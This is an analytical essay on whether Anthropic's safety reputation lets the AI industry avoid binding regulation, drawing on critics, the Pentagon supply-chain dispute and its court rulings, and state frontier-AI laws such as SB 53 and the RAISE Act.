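In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accuses Anthropic both of wanting rules that suit it and of wanting the industry to govern itself. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says. He does not think the same of Altman or Elon Musk. But he argues that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

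Karpf mainly objects that Amodei wants people to trust the AI industry to regulate itself. He adds that the rules Amodei asks for would always give Anthropic an edge over its competitors. The government would make every lab carry out the tests and audits that Anthropic already does. Karpf worries that these audits would not restrain Anthropic, while Erick Erickson also objected to making them compulsory, but because he thought they would burden start-ups.

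Karpf focuses on Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside each lab, like the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it and backs the requirement with the threat of large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He says he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators with the same skills work at nearby desks for a fifth of what employees earn, he argues, they will eventually apply to work for Anthropic. If they earn as much as employees, he expects the money to come from the same funders who are deeply invested in the company.

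Karpf thinks the arrangement would resemble Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. "In the absence of government enforcement, independent monitoring gets captured by industry," he writes. The comparison is good, but it supports a stronger conclusion than Karpf draws. American law already required Enron, as a listed company, to have its accounts audited. The audits failed partly because Enron paid its auditor and also bought consulting services from it. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors. So a law that only required every lab to admit evaluators might not be enough either, if the labs could choose and pay them.

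Calling the whole of Amodei's plan self-regulation also goes too far, because by Karpf's own account Amodei wants the government to make testing and auditing compulsory. The label is much more accurate for the parts that depend on the labs' own commitments. Karpf would prefer public enforcement, and he cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argued that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm their products cause.

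Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, as Karpf mentions in passing. This fits the legitimization thesis well, because if a responsible lab makes its less careful rivals look more acceptable, they should welcome its plans. Musk had endorsed one of Sacks's posts during the dispute a year earlier, in 2025, so the hostility of that year was not a settled view across the industry. But approving of an essay commits them to little, and both men may have liked the idea of slowing down more than any prospect of escaping the law.

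### The Center for AI Safety's statement

The broadest attack on Anthropic's reputation, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. Organised by the Center for AI Safety, it concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories say that Anthropic warns this technology could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

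More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, by Hiscott and Hendrycks' count, and some of them want opposite things. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models, while Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded the accelerationist movement e/acc. Another signatory, Tim Estes, chairs the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, as saying that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

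The phrase "self-serving regulation" probably made it easier for them to sign the same text. An accelerationist can read it as rules that shut out Anthropic's competitors, and a safety advocate as rules too weak to restrain Anthropic. The organisers' separate announcement accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, so they had weak rules in mind, at least in part. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) makes the same complaint about California's 2024 safety bill. Anthony Aguirre, who heads that institute and signed the statement, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and "push for binding legislation that requires their competitors to do the same". Verdon's signature does not show that he would support that.

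The statement comes close to the legitimization thesis but does not quite assert it, since its accusation is mainly about one company's power. Its signatories say that Anthropic's reputation helps the company attract money and staff and pursue its political ambitions, but not that this reputation has led legislators to leave the whole industry alone. They acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but single out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company".

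By publishing it, they may also have weakened the effect the thesis describes. A lab can reassure outsiders most easily when independent safety researchers vouch for it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted such researchers among its closest allies for most of its history, but that some prominent ones broke with it in the run-up to the IPO. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He added that many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic responded that it had tried to create a race to the top on safety and remained true to its vision.

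However, the break came late. If Anthropic's reputation calmed legislators, it probably did so mainly in the years when most safety researchers still approved of the company. The protests of November 2026 therefore cannot show that the thesis was false in 2025, though they make it less likely to hold in the future if legislators notice them.

### How a trusted lab could weaken a law

A responsible lab could also make a weak law look adequate, leaving the public with some binding rules but fewer than it might have had. Safety advocates raised this worry in October 2026, after the leak of a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, accused Anthropic of "trying to write its own laws". He granted that the most generous reading was that the draft was meant to let the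 government step in against the worst cases, but he thought "a bad joke" was a more accurate description.

After Anthropic's draft AI safety bill leaked, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, thought this response missed how the bill could shape negotiations. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that a company that circulates a bill shows legislators what it is asking for, so a weak draft becomes a "template or anchor" for whatever follows. If the lab with the strongest reputation for caution asks for only this much, a legislator who asks for more may look extreme. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026)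 reports that the company later said it would revise the bill.

A week later, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's bold stands and relatively strong safety culture, but wrote that a company can "both be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". This identifies a weakness in the reasoning that the legitimization thesis attributes to the public. People call Anthropic safer than OpenAI or xAI, but that doesn't show that self-governance is adequate, because the best lab in an industry could still be much too dangerous to leave unregulated.

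The 2025 attacks are weak evidence for or against this milder form of the thesis, because people who want almost no AI law will attack a company that proposes a modest law even if that law ends up replacing a stricter one.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation can help show how much the attacks should change anyone's mind. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the inference works.

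Suppose a person starts out undecided and gives the legitimization thesis a probability of 0.5. She thinks there was a 0.8 probability that opponents of regulation would attack Anthropic if the thesis were false. If it were true she puts the probability at 0.6, which is lower because some of them would have seen that Anthropic was useful, but still high because Anthropic supported state laws that they disliked. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives:

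(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.30 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.43

In 100 hypothetical cases like this one, the thesis is true in 50, and attacks follow in 30 of those. It is false in the other 50, and attacks follow in 40 of those. Attacks therefore occur in 70 cases, and the thesis is true in 30 of them, or about 43 percent. The attacks should make her slightly less confident in the thesis, but she would be wrong to abandon it.

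The result depends on how likely the attacks were if the thesis is true compared with how likely they were if it is false. Changing these two guesses can produce almost any answer:

| Chance of attacks if the thesis is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the thesis after the attacks | Who might choose these numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 | Someone who thinks opponents of regulation would recognise useful cover and protect it |
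| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.43 | Someone who thinks they would often attack it anyway |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | Someone who thinks they attack any lab that supports state AI laws |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 | Someone who thinks a lab famous for responsibility attracts more resentment |

Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. If attacks had been very unlikely either way, with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.08, the answer would still be 0.43. The ferocity of the attacks would therefore be evidence against the thesis only if it were much harder to explain assuming Anthropic was useful to its attackers than assuming it was not.

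It would also be a mistake to count Marc Andreessen, Sacks, Jensen Huang, Yann LeCun and Leading the Future as five independent pieces of evidence. Counting them that way, each with the ratio of 0.6 to 0.8, would lower the probability from 0.5 to about 0.19. But Andreessen published the argument about bootleggers two years before Sacks made his accusation, and Andreessen's firm helped to found Leading the Future. If one of the five had misjudged Anthropic, the others could easily have made the same mistake.

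### Intent and effect

The calculation treats the thesis as a single claim, but it could mean either that Anthropic cultivates its image in order to keep binding law away, or that the image has this effect whether or not Anthropic intends it. The attacks are much more relevant to the claim about intent than to the claim about effect.

A lab that was secretly trying to prevent regulation would want support from others with the same aim, and could privately assure them that they had nothing to fear. It is hard to see why they would then publicly accuse it of causing regulation. The publicity might help the lab, but its allies would risk losing a useful arrangement. Someone persuaded by this might put the probability of the attacks at 0.3 if the claim about intent is true and keep it at 0.8 if the claim is false. If she started with a probability of 0.5 that the claim is true, she would end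 at 0.27.

This result applies only to a lab that wants no law at all. A company might instead want a mild law in order to avoid a strict one. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, suspected OpenAI of something similar. She pointed out that OpenAI asked for regulation only of artificial general intelligence or of models above a certain threshold, which excluded everything it was already selling. A company with this plan would still annoy people who want no law, so their hostility is not evidence against the plan. Better evidence would be which bills the company weakened and which it left alone.

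The claim about effect concerns what legislators and voters think, and the attackers had no special insight into that. Anthropic could reassure a senator and infuriate Sacks in the same week. Someone who starts by giving the claim a probability of 0.5 might reasonably put the probability of attacks at 0.75 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. The attacks would then lower her estimate only to 0.48.

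The attacks could also have changed Anthropic's power to reassure people. They may have increased it by making the company look braver. If they instead made the public suspicious of every AI company, they may have reduced it and increased the demand for binding rules. A calculation that treats the attacks only as evidence leaves out both possibilities. Settling the matter would require looking at what legislators and the public did afterwards.

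### Four questions that divide the two readings

Four factual questions would do more to decide between the readings than further argument about what the attackers ought to have wanted:

1. **Were the attacks really about regulation?** If Sacks and others were angry mainly about party loyalty, chip exports or some other dispute, their hostility is poor evidence about whether Anthropic helps the industry avoid regulation. If they attacked it because it supported binding rules, the case against the thesis is stronger.
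2. **Did Anthropic drive the state laws, and does it gain from them?** A company that helped to pass laws with real penalties is a strange cover for an unregulated industry. If those laws cost it little and replaced stricter bills, the suspicion that it wanted weak law becomes more plausible.
3. **Did Anthropic change its position under attack?** If it went on supporting the same rules at some cost to itself, that counts against the claim about intent. If it asked for less, its opponents may have pushed it towards the role that the thesis describes.
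4. **Did industry self-governance gain acceptance?** This is the most direct test of the claim about effect. In October 2026 VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, wrote that the leading AI companies were creating a national self-governing structure. The thesis needs more than that. Legislators or the public would have to have accepted such a structure in place of binding law, and Anthropic's reputation would have to be part of the reason.

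## Whether the attacks were really about regulation

Anthropic had disputes with the Trump administration and its allies over more than state AI laws. It wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China, it restricted what police and soldiers could do with Claude, and its chief executive had opposed Trump's election. If these disputes caused the attacks, the attacks are poor evidence about AI industry self-governance.

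### Chip exports

In spring 2025 Anthropic asked the government to tighten a Biden-era system that sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips each could buy. According to TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!*, Anthropic wanted the government to lower the number of chips that middle-tier countries could buy without a licence, adjust the tiers to reflect each country's security and smuggling risks, and spend more on enforcement. Anthropic presented this as continuing Trump's policy. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions* quotes Anthropic's statement that the first Trump administration "correctly diagnosed" AI's place in the competition with China.

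Nvidia singled out a passage about smugglers who hid chips in prosthetic baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Its spokesperson replied on 1 May that American firms should "focus on innovation" instead of telling tall tales. Nvidia makes the chips, so it had an obvious commercial reason to object, and the quarrel explains much of why Jensen Huang criticised Dario Amodei so harshly that June.

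Export controls are binding rules too, so in a sense Nvidia was attacking Anthropic for supporting regulation. But these controls apply to chip sellers, and no AI lab's safety policy could replace them. The dispute therefore has almost no bearing on the legitimization thesis.

The dispute over chips may also have added to the White House's irritation, since the administration scrapped the tier system two weeks after Nvidia's reply. But it does not explain the rest of the hostility well. In October David Sacks complained about state laws and start-ups, not chips, and Leading the Future, the super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz helped to launch, campaigned for a federal framework for AI.

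### Limits on police use

Officials were already angry about Anthropic's usage rules a month before Sacks's post. On 17 September, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* that the company had refused requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement because it would make no exception to its ban on domestic surveillance. The ban limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration agency ICE could use Claude. In some cases Claude models were the only leading models cleared for top secret work, so contractors could not easily switch.

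Two senior officials told Albergotti that they suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively, based on its politics. One thought the company was passing moral judgement on how agencies did their jobs. Anthropic's policy did not define domestic surveillance in this context, whereas OpenAI prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which leaves room for lawful monitoring. A vague rule makes it easier to suspect biased enforcement, but the policy had long been in effect, and Albergotti's article gives no example of Anthropic enforcing it selectively for political reasons.

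This is a credible alternative explanation for the frustration that had built up over the months before Sacks posted. But the officials' anger did not stop the government from buying Claude. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in August 2025 the General Services Administration agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of government. Albergotti also noted that Anthropic had clashed with the administration over the moratorium on state AI laws. White House officials who disliked the company that autumn therefore had at least two reasons, and the anonymous officials did not say which mattered more.

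### The Pentagon dispute

The quarrel over usage rules became much more serious in 2026. Judge Rita Lin recounts it in her 27 August order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction on Claude and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and he thought AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address.

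On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. The demand applied equally to vendors that had lobbied against AI laws, which is good evidence that it had nothing to do with Anthropic's lobbying.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential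 to it. Amodei replied publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. He accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism, the movement whose donors Sacks had blamed for turning Americans against AI. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned AI regulation, state laws or start-ups.

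Amodei thought regulation was part of the reason. In a memo to employees that day, which a news site later published, he wrote that the department disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for holding to its red lines. He knew the negotiations better than almost anyone, but he was writing to his staff within hours of losing the government as a customer and had strong reason to attribute the loss to the company's principles.

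### What the courts decided

Hegseth relied on two different statutes, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. It won one case and lost the other.

In California, Lin struck down the designation made under a 2010 procurement law, along with Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, denied it due process and broken procurement law. A Pentagon official had written in a memorandum that the risk grew as Anthropic began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, the same official emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin found the email hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional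 powers. MeriTalk reported that she left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the second designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 law on supply chain security. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Katsas and Rao are Trump appointees and Henderson was appointed by another Republican president, so the vote did not follow party lines. Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* that Henderson had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

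The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law concerns the risk that "any person" will do so or "otherwise manipulate" it. The 2018 wording more easily covers an American company that builds its own limits into a product. Government lawyers had stressed that these were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

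The judges also read the facts differently. Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested, and that a dispute over an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin gave much less weight to what appear to be the same incidents. Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The military dispute began with a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Lawfare, a national security law publication, took a position between the two judges, granting that Claude raised some real concerns about a vendor's reliability but arguing that Hegseth had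 gone beyond what the law allows.

The rulings had different outcomes, but neither found that Anthropic was punished for supporting AI regulation. Katsas rejected the idea directly, writing that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation". Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for speech, namely its public criticism of how the Pentagon wanted to use AI. She did not find that its support for state laws played any part. The rulings don't exclude that motive, because judges work from the documents the parties give them and officials seldom write down embarrassing motives. But apart from Amodei's memo, there is little evidence that the designation was punishment for Anthropic's lobbying.

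Other companies' behaviour supports the same conclusion. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from four technology trade associations, from employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacities, and from Chamber of Progress. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, had blamed Anthropic for provoking the industry's super PAC by pushing for state AI laws. The only outside brief for the government came from a fellow of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. If the Pentagon had been acting on the industry's behalf against AI regulation, these associations would have had good reason to stay out of the case. They were mostly worried about their own members. After the appeals ruling, one of them, CCIA, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range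 of Activities* (2026) that the decision left government contractors uncertain about what now counts as a risk.

Neither case is necessarily over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the appeal, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive. In California, the government appealed in April against Lin's preliminary injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios expected the government to appeal against her August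 ruling as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### The limits on Mythos and Fable

The administration still worked with Anthropic on some matters. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, senior White House officials held talks with Amodei about Mythos, a new Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. The National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cites.

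On 12 June, the government told Anthropic to restrict its most powerful models, Mythos and Fable 5, to US nationals, citing the models' hacking abilities. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the restriction extended to Anthropic's own employees, many of whom are foreign. *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic staff were due at the White House three days later, and set the restriction against the "backdrop of enmity" left by the Pentagon dispute. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls because Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to a Washington Examiner video published with *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

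Officials lifted the controls within about five weeks, which they would have had little reason to do if they mainly wanted to cripple Anthropic. The security concern was at least plausible, since Anthropic had released Mythos only to selected organisations. So the episode is weak evidence of hostility of any kind.

It is better evidence of what the administration thought about regulation. Deciding who may use a model is a far heavier intervention than a transparency law like SB 53. Albergotti observed that safety experts had been calling for a pause on the most powerful models since ChatGPT appeared, and that the White House might now have imposed one. By June 2026, the administration was willing to impose binding rules on AI companies when it could write the rules itself. That may not have been true in October 2025, when Sacks made his accusation, because officials had seen much more capable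 models by the following summer.

### Party politics

Officials had reasons to see Anthropic as a Democratic company. Before the 2024 election, Amodei urged friends on Facebook to vote for Kamala Harris and compared Trump to a feudal warlord. Anthropic later hired several former Biden officials, including Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI. Sacks's remarks about "Woke AI" fit this view, and Trump's post in February 2026 was almost entirely about loyalty and ideology.

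Party loyalty explains the tone of these attacks better than a dislike of AI regulation does. It also helps explain why Sacks could praise SB 53 as a possible national framework and, within days, denounce Anthropic for its work in California. But loyalty and regulation are hard to separate in his case, because the acts he considered disloyal included Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium in Trump's tax and spending bill. Many Republican governors also opposed the moratorium, so it was not a simple test of party loyalty.

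Partisanship does not explain the investors' attacks. Marc Andreessen first made his complaint in 2023, when Joe Biden was president, and their super PAC spends heavily on both parties.

### Commercial rivalry

Many of the accusers and their funders were investors or rival executives who stood to gain if Anthropic lost. 404 Media remarked that Sacks and Elon Musk, by working directly for the president, had "found a much better way to influence AI regulation" in favour of their own investments.

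Federal law bars officials, including temporary ones like Sacks, from working on matters that affect their own finances. The government can waive the ban if it judges an official's interest too small to be likely to affect his work, and in 2025 the White House gave Sacks waivers for cryptocurrency and AI. The waivers let him do the job lawfully, but his investments may still have influenced him. A venture capitalist can favour light regulation out of conviction, experience and self-interest at once.

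Unlike chips or party loyalty, rivalry can be a motive for attacks that are really about regulation. A start-up investor who attacks Anthropic because state AI laws would cost him money is still attacking it over regulation. His financial motive makes the attack more informative about the legitimization thesis, which concerns who profits from the absence of law. Rivalry would undermine the evidence only if the complaint about regulation were a pretext for hurting a competitor.

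Some facts suggest that regulation was not a pretext for the attacks. Andreessen had made the same complaint when OpenAI was the best-known company asking for regulation. Leading the Future spent its attack money against Alex Bores, which would have been an indirect way to take customers from Anthropic if that were the aim. Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic a few months after Huang criticised its chief executive, so he evidently didn't want the company to fail.

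### How officials treated other supporters of regulation

The White House's treatment of Musk suggests that supporting an AI law was not enough to provoke officials when the supporter was a political ally. In 2024 Musk publicly backed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that was stricter than SB 53. Trump still made him a senior adviser in 2025, and that July Musk's company xAI received a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, as Anthropic did. The comparison is imperfect because Musk had also spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump, and he endorsed one bill, whereas Anthropic lobbied year after year.

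OpenAI is a less exact comparison. In 2023 Sam Altman proposed licensing, a heavier form of regulation than Anthropic sought from California. But he had dropped the proposal by February 2026, when OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal as Anthropic was losing its place there. A company that campaigned for state AI laws as persistently as Anthropic, but supported Trump and accepted the Pentagon's terms, would settle whether regulation motivated the attacks, but no frontier developer has done all three.

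### How much regulation explains

The answer differs a great deal from one attack to another:

| Attack | Most likely main cause | How much regulation explains |
|---|---|---|
| Huang's remarks, June 2025 | Limits on chip sales | Little, apart from export controls |
| Leading the Future, from August 2025 | Opposition to state AI laws and the people who write them | Nearly all |
| Posts by Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, October 2025 | State AI laws, with resentment of a perceived political opponent | Probably more than half |
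| Trump's ban and Hegseth's designation, February and March 2026 | Control over military use of AI, and Anthropic's public defiance | Very little |
| Limits on Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | The models' hacking abilities | Little or none as a motive for hostility |

These are judgements, and the one about Sacks and Krishnan is the least certain. Krishnan wrote almost entirely about safety groups and California's influence over other states, which is a complaint about regulation. Sacks began with regulation but moved to party loyalty within days, perhaps because loyalty was what he cared about, or because it was a more effective line of attack against a company that Reid Hoffman had just defended.

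The Pentagon's measures, the most damaging of the attacks, are therefore among the least informative about the legitimization thesis. Anthropic told Lin's court that together they could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, far more than any post by Sacks was likely to. The investors' campaign and the October posts cost Anthropic much less, but they are better evidence that opponents of AI law feared the company.

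The Pentagon dispute does bear on self-governance, because Hegseth was attacking a rule that Anthropic had made for itself. He objected that "unelected tech executives" should not decide how the armed forces fight. Many people who want binding AI laws would agree with him on that, whatever they think of autonomous weapons. Anthropic's policy applied only to Claude, so the Pentagon could look for another vendor, whereas a statute restricting the same uses would have applied to the Pentagon and all its suppliers.

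## Whether Anthropic drove the state laws and gains from them

David Sacks said Anthropic was "principally responsible" for what the states were doing about AI. By calling this regulatory capture, he also implied that the resulting rules favour Anthropic over its competitors. Legislative records and the laws themselves provide much of the evidence needed to settle both claims.

### How much state AI law concerns frontier models

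Sacks's word "frenzy" is a fair description of the volume of state AI bills. State legislators introduced 1,208 in 2025 and enacted 144, compared with 634 and 99 the year before, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. But most of these bills did not concern the models Anthropic trains or the dangers it warns about. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) reported that 301 of the 1,080 bills counted so far that year addressed deepfakes, and that 68 of those had become law.

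Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, made a narrower count for the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data policy. They excluded bills that mention AI only in passing or deal with subjects such as criminal law and elections, which left 210 that could affect how private companies build or use AI. Only 2.9 percent of these concerned frontier or foundation models. Another 5.4 percent fell under "AI safety", their label for bills on matters such as safety testing and whistleblowers. Together that is about 20 bills at most. By October, 20 bills with direct effects on industry had passed both chambers of a legislature, and two of those, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, dealt with frontier models.

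The laws most likely to trouble an ordinary start-up regulate particular uses of AI. Gluck and colleagues found that such bills made up more than 40 percent of those that put duties on industry, and that they often target the companies that deploy an AI system rather than those that trained it. Illinois, for example, barred licensed therapists from using AI for anything beyond supplementary support. A campaign for transparency about catastrophic risk does little to explain such a law.

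Chelsea Canada of the National Conference of State Legislatures said Congress's failure to act was a key driver of the surge in state AI legislation, according to PYMNTS. She compared AI with data privacy, where many states also passed their own laws because there was no federal standard.

Sacks would have a better case if he meant that Anthropic preserved all these laws by opposing the federal moratorium. But many Republican governors and most state attorneys general opposed it too, and they probably influenced senators more than one AI company did. Anthropic is not "principally responsible" for state AI law in general, though it could be for the few laws that deal with frontier models.

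### Who wrote and backed the frontier bills

Anthropic was a hesitant supporter of the first of these bills, California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener wrote in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill, summarises SB 1047's provisions. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. They would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties for harm would have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for repeat offences.

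In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to drop a planned regulatory body and to punish companies mainly after a catastrophe, instead of enforcing safety standards in advance. Legislators made some of the changes. In August Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

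SB 1047 was a good opportunity for a company that wanted heavy rules to crush its competitors, but Anthropic asked for lighter ones. That counts against Sacks's accusation, though some safety advocates still hold the episode against Anthropic. Amodei explained his reasons in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so early legislation might have created "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and missed the real dangers.

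After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group of academics and policy experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and later revised it to follow the group's report. California lets outside groups formally sponsor bills they promote, and three sponsored SB 53: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. More than 50 organisations registered their support, including unions, parents' groups, the University of California and Anthropic, the only frontier developer among them.

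The opponents were mostly trade associations. Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and three others opposed SB 53 outright. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two more opposed it unless legislators amended it. These registered positions don't show how much anyone spent or what they asked for in private.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). The state Senate had already approved an earlier version 37 to 0, so Anthropic can hardly have been the reason the bill passed there. Its support may have mattered to Newsom, who had vetoed Wiener's previous attempt but signed SB 53 on 29 September. Amodei says Anthropic was also involved before the endorsement, proposing an early version of the exemption for smaller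 companies.

Three days before Anthropic endorsed the bill, legislators weakened it, which the committee's staff wrote was meant to address opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) said it also wanted developers to disclose more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules, but it did not ask legislators to restore the audits.

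Anthropic had even less to do with New York's RAISE Act. Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote it. When the Legislature passed it in June 2025, Jack Clark wrote on X that Anthropic had no official position on it, and he worried that large fines for minor violations could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December, after Sacks's accusation, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

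The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that an audit requirement was dropped during months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence".

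In Illinois, Senator Mary Edly-Allen brought back third-party audits in a bill she filed in February 2026, and her SB 315, which also required them, became law in early July. Capitol News Illinois reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, while TechNet objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standard to follow. Edly-Allen's bills came months after Sacks's post, so they cannot be evidence for what he said in it, but Anthropic's support for SB 315 shows that it kept backing state laws.

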